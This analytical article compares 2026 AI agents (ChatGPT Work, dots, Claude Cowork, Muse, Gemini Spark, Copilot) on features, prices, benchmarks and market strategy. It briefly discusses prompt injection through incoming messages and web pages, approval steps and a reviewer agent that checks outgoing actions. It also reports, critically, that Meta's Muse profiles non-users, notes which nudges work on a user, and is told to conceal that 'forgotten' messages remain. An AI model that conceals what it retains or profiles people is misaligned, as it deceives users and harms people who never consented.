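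The garden-centre manager could prepare her sales deck with either of them. The practical differences are in what each can do in the apps it connects to. If her company used Microsoft 365, for instance, Claude could update her files in OneDrive and email the finished deck to the directors. But it could only read messages in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, so she would have to post the deck there herself.

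Anthropic promises that "nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it". In its example, Claude prepares a briefing at six in the morning and drafts a follow-up email but doesn't send it. This is a safe way to run a scheduled task, because an instruction hidden in an incoming message can't make Claude send anything before the user has reviewed it. OpenAI lets users loosen the permissions for some apps so that the agent acts without asking, which saves time but removes this protection.

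The companies also made opposite choices about memory. OpenAI decided that ChatGPT Work would not rely heavily on past chats unless the user asked it to. On 25 August, Anthropic merged Claude's chat and Cowork memory and turned this on by default for consumers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. If the manager had told Claude in a chat that she was thinking of closing the York shop, Cowork would have that information when it explained York's poor sales. This might improve the explanation, but she would need to keep her private doubts off the slides. Anthropic keeps topics such as health and beliefs out of memory unless the user chooses to include them, but a plan to close a shop doesn't clearly fall under either.

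### Two starting points

Anthropic built its business on companies and programmers who were already paying. Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* attributes Anthropic's strong position with these customers largely to Claude Code and Cowork.

Many of the features Anthropic added in 2026 are for organisations rather than home users. A law firm can tag projects with its client numbers and see what Claude costs for each case. A hospital can set Claude up to meet American rules on health data, and a manager can get a report on where her team's sessions run into problems. A large organisation may need these features before it lets thousands of employees use an agent.

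OpenAI started with an enormous audience that mostly paid nothing, and it has to persuade those people that they have work for an agent. Letting them try ChatGPT Work for free therefore makes sense. Anthropic has less reason to offer free agent work because its customers already have tasks they want to delegate.

The results so far favour Anthropic's approach. In the third quarter OpenAI's revenue ran at $40 billion a year, below the $47 billion Anthropic had reportedly reached in May. Anthropic also made an adjusted operating profit in that quarter, while OpenAI made a large loss. But Anthropic may find it harder to keep growing if it runs out of companies ready to buy, and OpenAI has about 1.1 billion weekly users who might eventually pay.

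### Are the two companies converging?

Jenny Xiao, the former OpenAI researcher turned investor, told the Financial Times in June that the companies' strategies were converging. She said that a year earlier OpenAI had wanted to "swing for the fences" while Anthropic wanted to "make money first". Now, she said, both were aiming for a stock market listing, and "investors care more about money than dreams".

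She was right that the companies were becoming more alike. Their products grew closer in the second half of the year, as their release dates in 2026 show:

| Feature | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Office agent built from a coding agent | 12 January | 9 July |
| Computer use in the desktop agent | 23 March | 16 April |
| Office agent on the web and phones | 7 July | 9 July |
| Chat and office agent without separate modes | 16 September | 24 November |
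| Own tools for shared documents | 16 September | 29 September |
| Agent that offers help unprompted | 21 October | 29 September |

Some of these were previews or limited releases, so the dates mark when the first users got each feature. Anthropic was usually first, but for the last feature, OpenAI's Dots came out three weeks before Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a "proactive agent".

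The fourth row matters most because OpenAI's goal in June was to spare people from having to choose a tool. Anthropic's paying subscribers could ask a quick question or request a whole report in the same conversation more than two months before OpenAI began testing its combined version.

Xiao's explanation for the convergence is weaker. OpenAI's move towards business customers began in March, when Fidji Simo, alarmed by Anthropic's gains, told staff that the company had to "nail productivity". OpenAI would have worried about losing customers with or without a listing. If the listing had been driving the strategy, the pressure should have eased in August, when the likely date moved to 2027, but OpenAI launched dots and Space the next month. It was still raising money privately, though, so investors' opinions mattered all year.

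Anthropic's behaviour is also hard to explain as a turn from dreams to money, because by Xiao's own account it had put money first all along. In 2026 it offered more for private life. In January, Claude became able to read health and fitness data from a phone. Since November, American subscribers have been able to link their bank accounts and ask Claude about their spending. These features make Anthropic more like OpenAI, but both are available only to subscribers.

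Pressure from investors better explains what OpenAI gave up, such as the Sora video app, than what OpenAI and Anthropic built. Both companies had found that a coding agent could do office work, and each could see which of the other's products people wanted.

### The July contest over usage limits

OpenAI and Anthropic competed most openly in the week after ChatGPT Work came out, while OpenAI was loosening its limits. Within hours after OpenAI announced that it had passed 7 million, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% and extended a promotional price for its Claude Fable 5 model until 19 July.

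董 suggests that readers can draw their own conclusions from the timing. The link is plausible, but Anthropic also had other reasons to give users more. Lawfare reported in October that the US government had made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June. The model came back only on 1 July, and customers who had lost Anthropic's best model for almost three weeks might have needed a reason to return. Anthropic had also said on 7 July, before OpenAI's release, that it would keep Cowork's limits at double the usual level until 5 August. OpenAI's announcement may therefore have affected only the timing or size of the July increase.

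Whatever the reason, a programmer who paid for Claude Code could now do 50% more work each week for the same fee. Anthropic's offer was much the same kind of price cut as OpenAI's own resets, though Sam Altman implied that rivals, unlike OpenAI, did not respect their users.

### The price cuts from September to November

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and kept its basic price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But the price of text the model had already processed fell by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Because agents reread so much, this made long tasks much cheaper but hardly affected short questions.

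Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it said matched Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than the previous Opus. OpenAI followed within a week with its own cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

In November, Anthropic cut the price of its top model again. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports a 20% reduction, to $8 for input and $40 for output. OpenAI charges the same input and output prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, but twice as much for cached text.

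The 100-step task from the section on prices shows how much these cuts were worth. Anthropic now charges $0.20 per million cached tokens. If November's 20% cut also applied to cached tokens, the price was $0.25 in September and $1 before that.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $13.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $6.50 |
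| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $5.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $7.05 |

The task became about 61% cheaper on Anthropic's best model in five months, mostly because of the September cut. Fable 5 originally cost the same as GPT-6 Astra for this task. Fable 5.1 cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra until OpenAI cut its price for cached text in November.

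Fable 5.2 is about a quarter cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra in this example, but the real gap is probably smaller because the calculation leaves out Anthropic's charge for storing text in the cache. One model may also need more steps than the other. A model that manages its work well can save more money than a discount does. 董 describes a Cognition coding product that, with Fable 5 in charge, finished jobs for less than Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5 delegated the work sensibly and edited no code itself in 81% of the runs it led.

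### Staff who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI

Cat Wu, who had led product work on Claude Code, left Anthropic at the end of October and joined OpenAI. She announced both moves on social media. Jiemian's *前Claude Code产品负责人宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) reports that she became head of product management for OpenAI's core products on 5 November, after two years at Anthropic, where she also worked on Cowork. She works with Thibault Sottiaux, who runs those products, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI*.

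Two of her colleagues left within the same fortnight: Anthony Morris, a main creator of the desktop version, and Thariq Shihipar, a Claude Code engineer. Sina's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026) reports that Shihipar announced on 26 November that he had also joined OpenAI.

Wu's experience fills a gap at OpenAI. Sottiaux became known for a tool for programmers, while Wu had helped turn such a tool into a product for office work. In her announcement, she praised OpenAI for bringing AI to more than a billion people, a far larger audience than Anthropic's.

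She moved too late to affect anything OpenAI had released by DevDay, and a few departures are weak evidence about Anthropic as a whole. They may make the two companies' products even more similar, since the same people have now helped design both.

### Which company's agents do better work?

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is the most relevant test for someone who wants to hand over a whole job. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how many of the results people judge to be at least as good as a professional's, with no credit for half-finished projects.

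At first, the best agent managed 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Cowork's software, and then 15.8% for Fable 5. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to the table of results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. These are some of the results from that table:

| Test | What the agent has to do | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
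|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write changes that a software project would accept | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Carry out software engineering work | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| AutomationBench | Run business workflows | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operate a computer | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
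| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Do knowledge work, marked against a list of criteria | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% |

Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on all six tests. It scored almost twice as high on the freelance projects but only a few points higher on the two coding tests.

Part of the reason may be that the index gives no credit for partial success. Suppose a project has 20 parts and the client rejects it if any one of them is wrong. An agent that gets each part right 92% of the time completes 19% of its projects. At 96%, it completes 44%. A modest improvement in quality can therefore double both the score and the number of jobs worth handing over. The index is not misleading in that respect, but it exaggerates how much more skilful the newer model is.

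Even at 41.3%, nearly six in ten projects fall short of a professional's standard, and a client who doesn't know which ones will still have to check them all.

Most people who use Claude for office work should not expect the top score either, because Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work and keeps Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical jobs. On the freelance projects, Opus 5.5 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. On AA-Briefcase, which also uses Elo ratings, Opus 5.5 scored 1800 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1569. With that gap, the higher-rated model would normally win about 79% of comparisons.

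Anthropic chose which tests to publish, though it included AutomationBench, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9%. A bigger limitation is that the table in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, omits GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that month. The table therefore compares Anthropic's models with one that OpenAI has since replaced. The lead had changed before. 董 wrote that in July many developers again saw OpenAI as the leader in AI coding, after GPT-5.6 Sol came second in a ranking based on 7,800 real agent tasks.

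The table also compares models alone, but customers buy a model together with the software around it. Codex clearly beat Claude Code in Microsoft's test on office files earlier in the year. That result is out of date too, but it shows that Anthropic has not led on every kind of office work.

### Grok Build

SpaceX is a third large supplier of AI coding tools. The company, which has owned Elon Musk's AI developer xAI since February 2026, bought Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, DevOps.com reported. Cursor became popular as a program for writing code with AI that let people choose models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

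The new name ties it to SpaceX's own Grok models, which were not the best available. Musk said on 10 November that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK, but he expected Grok 5 to overtake it within two or three months. Until then, if Grok Build keeps offering rivals' models, part of what its customers pay will go to OpenAI and Anthropic. If it offers only Grok, programmers who want a stronger model can switch to Codex or Claude Code.

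## Meta, Google and Microsoft: rival assistants

To find the lease on the York shop, the garden-centre manager's dot has to look in Google Drive, and Google sells an agent that can do the same job. OpenAI often relies on a competitor's product in this way. ChatGPT is the most used AI assistant, with over 1.2 billion weekly users, but OpenAI has no operating system or social network, and it has offered document tools only since September. Most people keep their files, messages and photos with other companies. Three of the largest, Meta, Google and Microsoft, now offer agents.

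### Muse, Meta's free agent

Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, three weeks before OpenAI introduced dots. Like a dot, Muse is a personal agent with its own cloud computer. It keeps working after its user closes the app, and it makes suggestions unprompted. People can message it in the Muse app or WhatsApp. Meta (2026) promised it would be free "for most of what people need".

Meta's other apps hold information that OpenAI doesn't have. In one of Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video that a user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, then suggests a menu for her dinner party and checks her friends' dietary restrictions before sending the invitations. ChatGPT could write the same list, but the user would have to give it the recipe first.

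If she asks Muse to order the groceries, it opens a shop's website in the browser on its cloud computer. A second agent, called Sentinel, must approve everything Muse sends to the internet, whereas OpenAI's automatic reviewer checks only actions that cross limits set in advance. Muse asks her before it buys anything, then pays through Link, a service from the payment company Stripe that creates a single-use card number. Muse can't see her real card details or her passwords, so hidden text on a web page can't trick it into revealing them. Such text could still trick Muse into choosing the wrong product, a mistake she can catch when Muse asks for her approval.

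*Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, and that a quarter of them used it daily. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives lower figures, from internal data a few weeks after the launch. More than 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way.

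Muse therefore took about a month to match ChatGPT agent's best week. The comparison favors Muse because it was free and ChatGPT agent was not. Codex and ChatGPT Work, which people can also try for free, had about ten times as many weekly users in October. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users over several months, and it is too early to know whether Muse will keep its own.

In December, Meta opened Muse to people in the European Union, within days of OpenAI doing the same with dots. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests using the assistant to book a ski weekend in the French Alps or to find clothes in Milan from saved Instagram videos.

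### A cut of each sale

Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. Shopping is the most common use of Muse, and the average purchase is over $200. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said demand was so high in the first week that Stripe had to raise credit limits. Muse has no advertising, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, and heavy users can pay for more.

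Osmonbekov gives no figure for the fee, but a 3% fee on a $200 purchase would bring Meta $6. In August, OpenAI's advertising was bringing in about $1.10 a year for each free user, so one sale through Muse could be worth more than five years of advertising to a free ChatGPT user. At the list price of GPT-6.2 Sol, $6 would also pay for three of the 100-step tasks from the section on prices, so a fee on sales could support a free agent.

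Zuckerberg said Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user, and he expects Muse to earn more than that in time. At $6 a sale, Meta would need 50 purchases, or $10,000 of shopping, per person per year to earn $300. With a 10% fee, it would need 15 purchases, or $3,000. His forecast requires either a high fee or people who do a large part of their shopping through Muse.

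The fee also gives Meta an interest in what Muse recommends. If someone asks whether to repair a broken dishwasher or replace it, Meta would earn money if she bought a new one from a participating shop, but nothing if her neighbour fixed the old one. Shops also have reason to be cautious, because Muse could influence which sellers people find. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, admitted that adoption by businesses "will likely be uneven". OpenAI met similar resistance from merchants with Instant Checkout.

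Meta can afford to wait for them. Its advertising brought in $63.1 billion in the third quarter, more than six times OpenAI's total revenue. But the company spent almost $35 billion on servers, data centres and other equipment, and more cash went out than came in.

### What Muse records about people

In *Meta's new motto*, Fried (2026) calls Meta's emphasis on privacy a major shift for a company built on extensive use of customer data. Meta keeps each person's Muse on a separate virtual computer, lets people opt out of having their conversations used for training, and does not share those conversations with its advertising systems. These measures limit who else can access the data, but the main complaint is about how much Muse itself collects.

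Harry Booth read the internal instructions of Muse, Meta's AI agent, for his Time article *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). Every hour, Muse updates its notes on its user and on people who appear in her chats, messages and emails. The notes cover how she met them, what interests they share and what they have argued about. Muse also records what kind of prompting works on her. One example in the instructions describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

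Meta did not dispute this. A spokesperson replied that Muse remembers what users choose to share, including about other people, so that it can be helpful, and that users can tell it to forget things. That is a fair answer for users, but not for their friends, who made no such choice. If a man emails his sister about his divorce, her Muse may add it to its notes on him, even if he has never used the product. Krištopaitytė (2026) warns in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that the information could come from any of Meta's 3.9 billion users. Dots raise part of the same problem.

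After Muse "forgets" a fact at a user's request, the message in which the user shared it may stay in the chat, and Meta instructs Muse not to mention this. That is hard to defend, because a user who asks an agent to forget something probably wants to know what remains. Meta deserves some credit for letting users read the instructions, which is how Booth found the problem.

At launch, Meta promised that by the end of the year it would release an encrypted version that even Meta could not read. This would address worries about Meta's own access, but Muse would presumably still keep notes on people who had not agreed to it.

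The instructions tell Muse that it is "not a chatbot" and that it is "becoming someone". Meta, too, wants users to see its agent as more than a chatbot, although people use it by sending messages, as they do with a dot.

### OpenAI's decision to start with paying users

OpenAI did the opposite with dots, starting with paying users. Sam Altman promised a product for billions of people but gave no date.

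Charging users makes sense for the work that early testers gave their dots. Casey Newton estimated that his dot did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of his own effort, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Someone who earns more than $12 an hour would recover the $20 monthly price of Plus in one such session. A person who wants help buying running shoes saves less time and is less likely to subscribe, but the shop may be willing to pay for the sale. Each company is asking whoever gains most from the use of its agent to pay.

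OpenAI has been less clear than Meta about whom its agent is for. In *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*, Scribner (2026) calls dots the company's "biggest consumer bet", while the headline on Newton's estimate calls them work-focused. The analyst Benedict Evans found OpenAI's launch video "rather confused" because it combined cute characters and wedding planning with examples for software engineers at startups. A dot can do both kinds of task, but an unclear purpose had already hurt ChatGPT agent.

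### Gemini Spark and Google's own apps

Google's equivalent is Gemini Spark, an agent that works in the background on longer tasks. In late July, Google opened it to AI Pro subscribers in the United States and to subscribers on the more expensive AI Ultra plan in most other countries, according to *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026). It was not yet available in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Google Rolls Out Gemini Spark In India* that AI Pro subscribers in India got it within days. In October, Google began giving subscribers on both plans a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon* (Li, 2026).

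Google charges for its agent, as OpenAI does for dots, even though Google has one of the world's largest advertising businesses. This suggests Meta is making an unusual bet by giving Muse away.

Spark works in Gmail, Docs and Sheets, where many people already keep the information an agent needs. In July Google enabled Spark to read comments in Sheets and Slides, according to *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you* (Gangwar, 2026). The garden-centre manager's accountant, for example, might leave a comment in the June sales spreadsheet explaining that York's total is missing a weekend of card payments. ChatGPT can read such a comment only if Google's connection supplies it or the agent opens the spreadsheet on screen. Google can design the agent and the spreadsheet to work together, while OpenAI can do this only in Space, which few companies have had time to adopt.

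Google also owns Android and the leading search engine, so it can put Gemini in front of people who never looked for an assistant. Gemini still trails ChatGPT, which in the spring had about as many users in a week as Gemini had in a month.

### Copilot and Microsoft's two roles

Kelly (2026) reports in *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants to make its assistant Copilot the new "OS for work". By this he means the place where people start a task and reach their other programs. Nick Turley had a similar hope for ChatGPT, but Microsoft already has Windows and Office to build on.

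Microsoft's agent for office tasks, Copilot Cowork, does much the same work as ChatGPT Work and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) describes finance teams turning forecasts from several workbooks into a board memo, and lawyers checking a stack of agreements against their company's standard terms. In November Microsoft added task suggestions, which address the same problem as the unprompted help from dots.

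At Ignite, its annual conference, Microsoft also presented Copilot Home, Autopilot, Workspaces and Code, which *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes as new ways to use the assistant. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features, but only 76 were generally available, and most of those 76 were for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Autopilot, Workspaces and Code required a place in an early-access programme, an extra licence or both. Office workers immediately got Home and a way to use Office inside Copilot.

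Microsoft is both a partner and a competitor of OpenAI. It has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and held about 27% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, although later fundraising has probably reduced that share. Forlini notes that people can assign work to dots through Microsoft Teams, but ChatGPT Work competes with Microsoft's Copilot Cowork for the same customers.

This arrangement protects Microsoft better than OpenAI. If an accounts department chooses ChatGPT Work over Copilot, Microsoft loses a sale but benefits as a shareholder, and it probably still sells the department Excel. If the department chooses Copilot, OpenAI earns nothing unless Microsoft pays to use its models.

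### When Meta closed WhatsApp to rivals

In October 2025 Meta barred rival AI companies from using the connection that lets businesses link their systems to WhatsApp. The ban affected ChatGPT and smaller assistants. According to The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), complaints came from the French startup Agentik, a Spanish company and The Interaction Company of California, which makes the assistant Poke. The European Commission opened an investigation in December.

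Meta then offered to let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission considered the fee too high for them to stay in business, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continued. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and that Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

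Meta said it would appeal, arguing that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use for free a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. The complaint is reasonable about OpenAI, which can afford to pay, but much less so about Poke or Agentik. A fee that only rivals pay also gives Meta's own assistant an advantage, whatever the reason for the fee.

The Commission published its full decision in October. It rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

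By then Meta had launched Muse, which people can use in WhatsApp. Now that Muse is available to Europeans, the order will determine whether it has to compete with ChatGPT and other assistants in the app. The order does not cover the United States, where Meta can set its own terms unless a court or regulator intervenes.

### How other companies could limit OpenAI's agents

Google or Microsoft could make OpenAI's agents less useful without banning them completely. Either could charge for access, let an agent read files but not change them, or offer new features to its own agent first. Even a partial limit can keep an agent from finishing a job, as Claude's inability to post in Teams shows.

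If Google closed its plugin, a dot could open Google Drive in a browser and sign in with the manager's password. This would be slower and less reliable than using the plugin, as with Operator, and Google could try to block automated visitors. The manager could move her files to Space instead, but only if her colleagues moved too.

Google and Microsoft have good reasons not to go that far. Companies pay for their office programs and may object if they can't choose which agent works with their files. Blocking outside agents from Office would also hurt OpenAI, which Microsoft partly owns. The WhatsApp case shows that regulators can intervene, though Meta's rivals waited about eight months for the order.

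The rules for shopping agents are not yet settled. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for secure dealings between people's agents and businesses' agents. Meta's Susan Li expects agents eventually to stop using websites the way people do. If she is right and shops adopt the standard, OpenAI will be less able to fall back on having its agent click through websites, and it would need to support rules that Meta helped write. That could work well if the standard is as open as the Anthropic standard that ChatGPT already uses for partner apps.

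OpenAI is trying to depend less on other companies, with Space and its own password manager and payment wallet. It also plans to make hardware, which Altman has called "something that's worth waiting for". A device would give OpenAI some control over what its agents may do, but it would take years to reach as many people as Android or Windows.

### The four companies compared

| | OpenAI | Meta | Google | Microsoft |
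|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | ChatGPT Work and dots | Muse | Gemini Spark | Copilot Cowork and Autopilot |
| Audience | Over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users | 3.9 billion users of its apps; over 10 million had set up Muse by October | 900 million monthly Gemini users in the spring | Mainly organisations that use Microsoft 365 |
| Price to the user | Work free on the desktop with limits; dots from the Plus plan | Free, with paid plans for heavier use | AI Pro or AI Ultra subscription | Autopilot needs early access, an extra licence or both |
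| Personal data in its own products | Past chats and files in Space | Social media activity, such as saved Instagram videos | Gmail, Docs and Sheets | Outlook, Teams and Office files |
| Main source of income | Subscriptions and business customers | Advertising, with a planned fee on sales | Advertising | Business software and cloud services |

The row on data shows what each company already holds, though its agent may need permission to read it. Users of Muse, for example, choose which apps it can connect to. But giving an agent access to an account at the same company is easier than linking it to another company's service, and many people will do whatever is easiest.

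For an office that already uses Google's or Microsoft's programs, that company's own agent is the obvious first choice, so OpenAI has to offer better work or a lower price to win the customer. It has a real chance, since Codex and ChatGPT Work grew quickly without an established office suite behind them. Among home users, OpenAI's main problem is price, because a dot requires a subscription, while Muse is free to start using in the countries where it is available.

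Offering dots for free would cost OpenAI more than offering Muse for free costs Meta, even if both were equally expensive to run. OpenAI relies heavily on subscriptions, and dots are now one reason to pay for Plus. Meta had no comparable subscription income to lose when it made Muse free.
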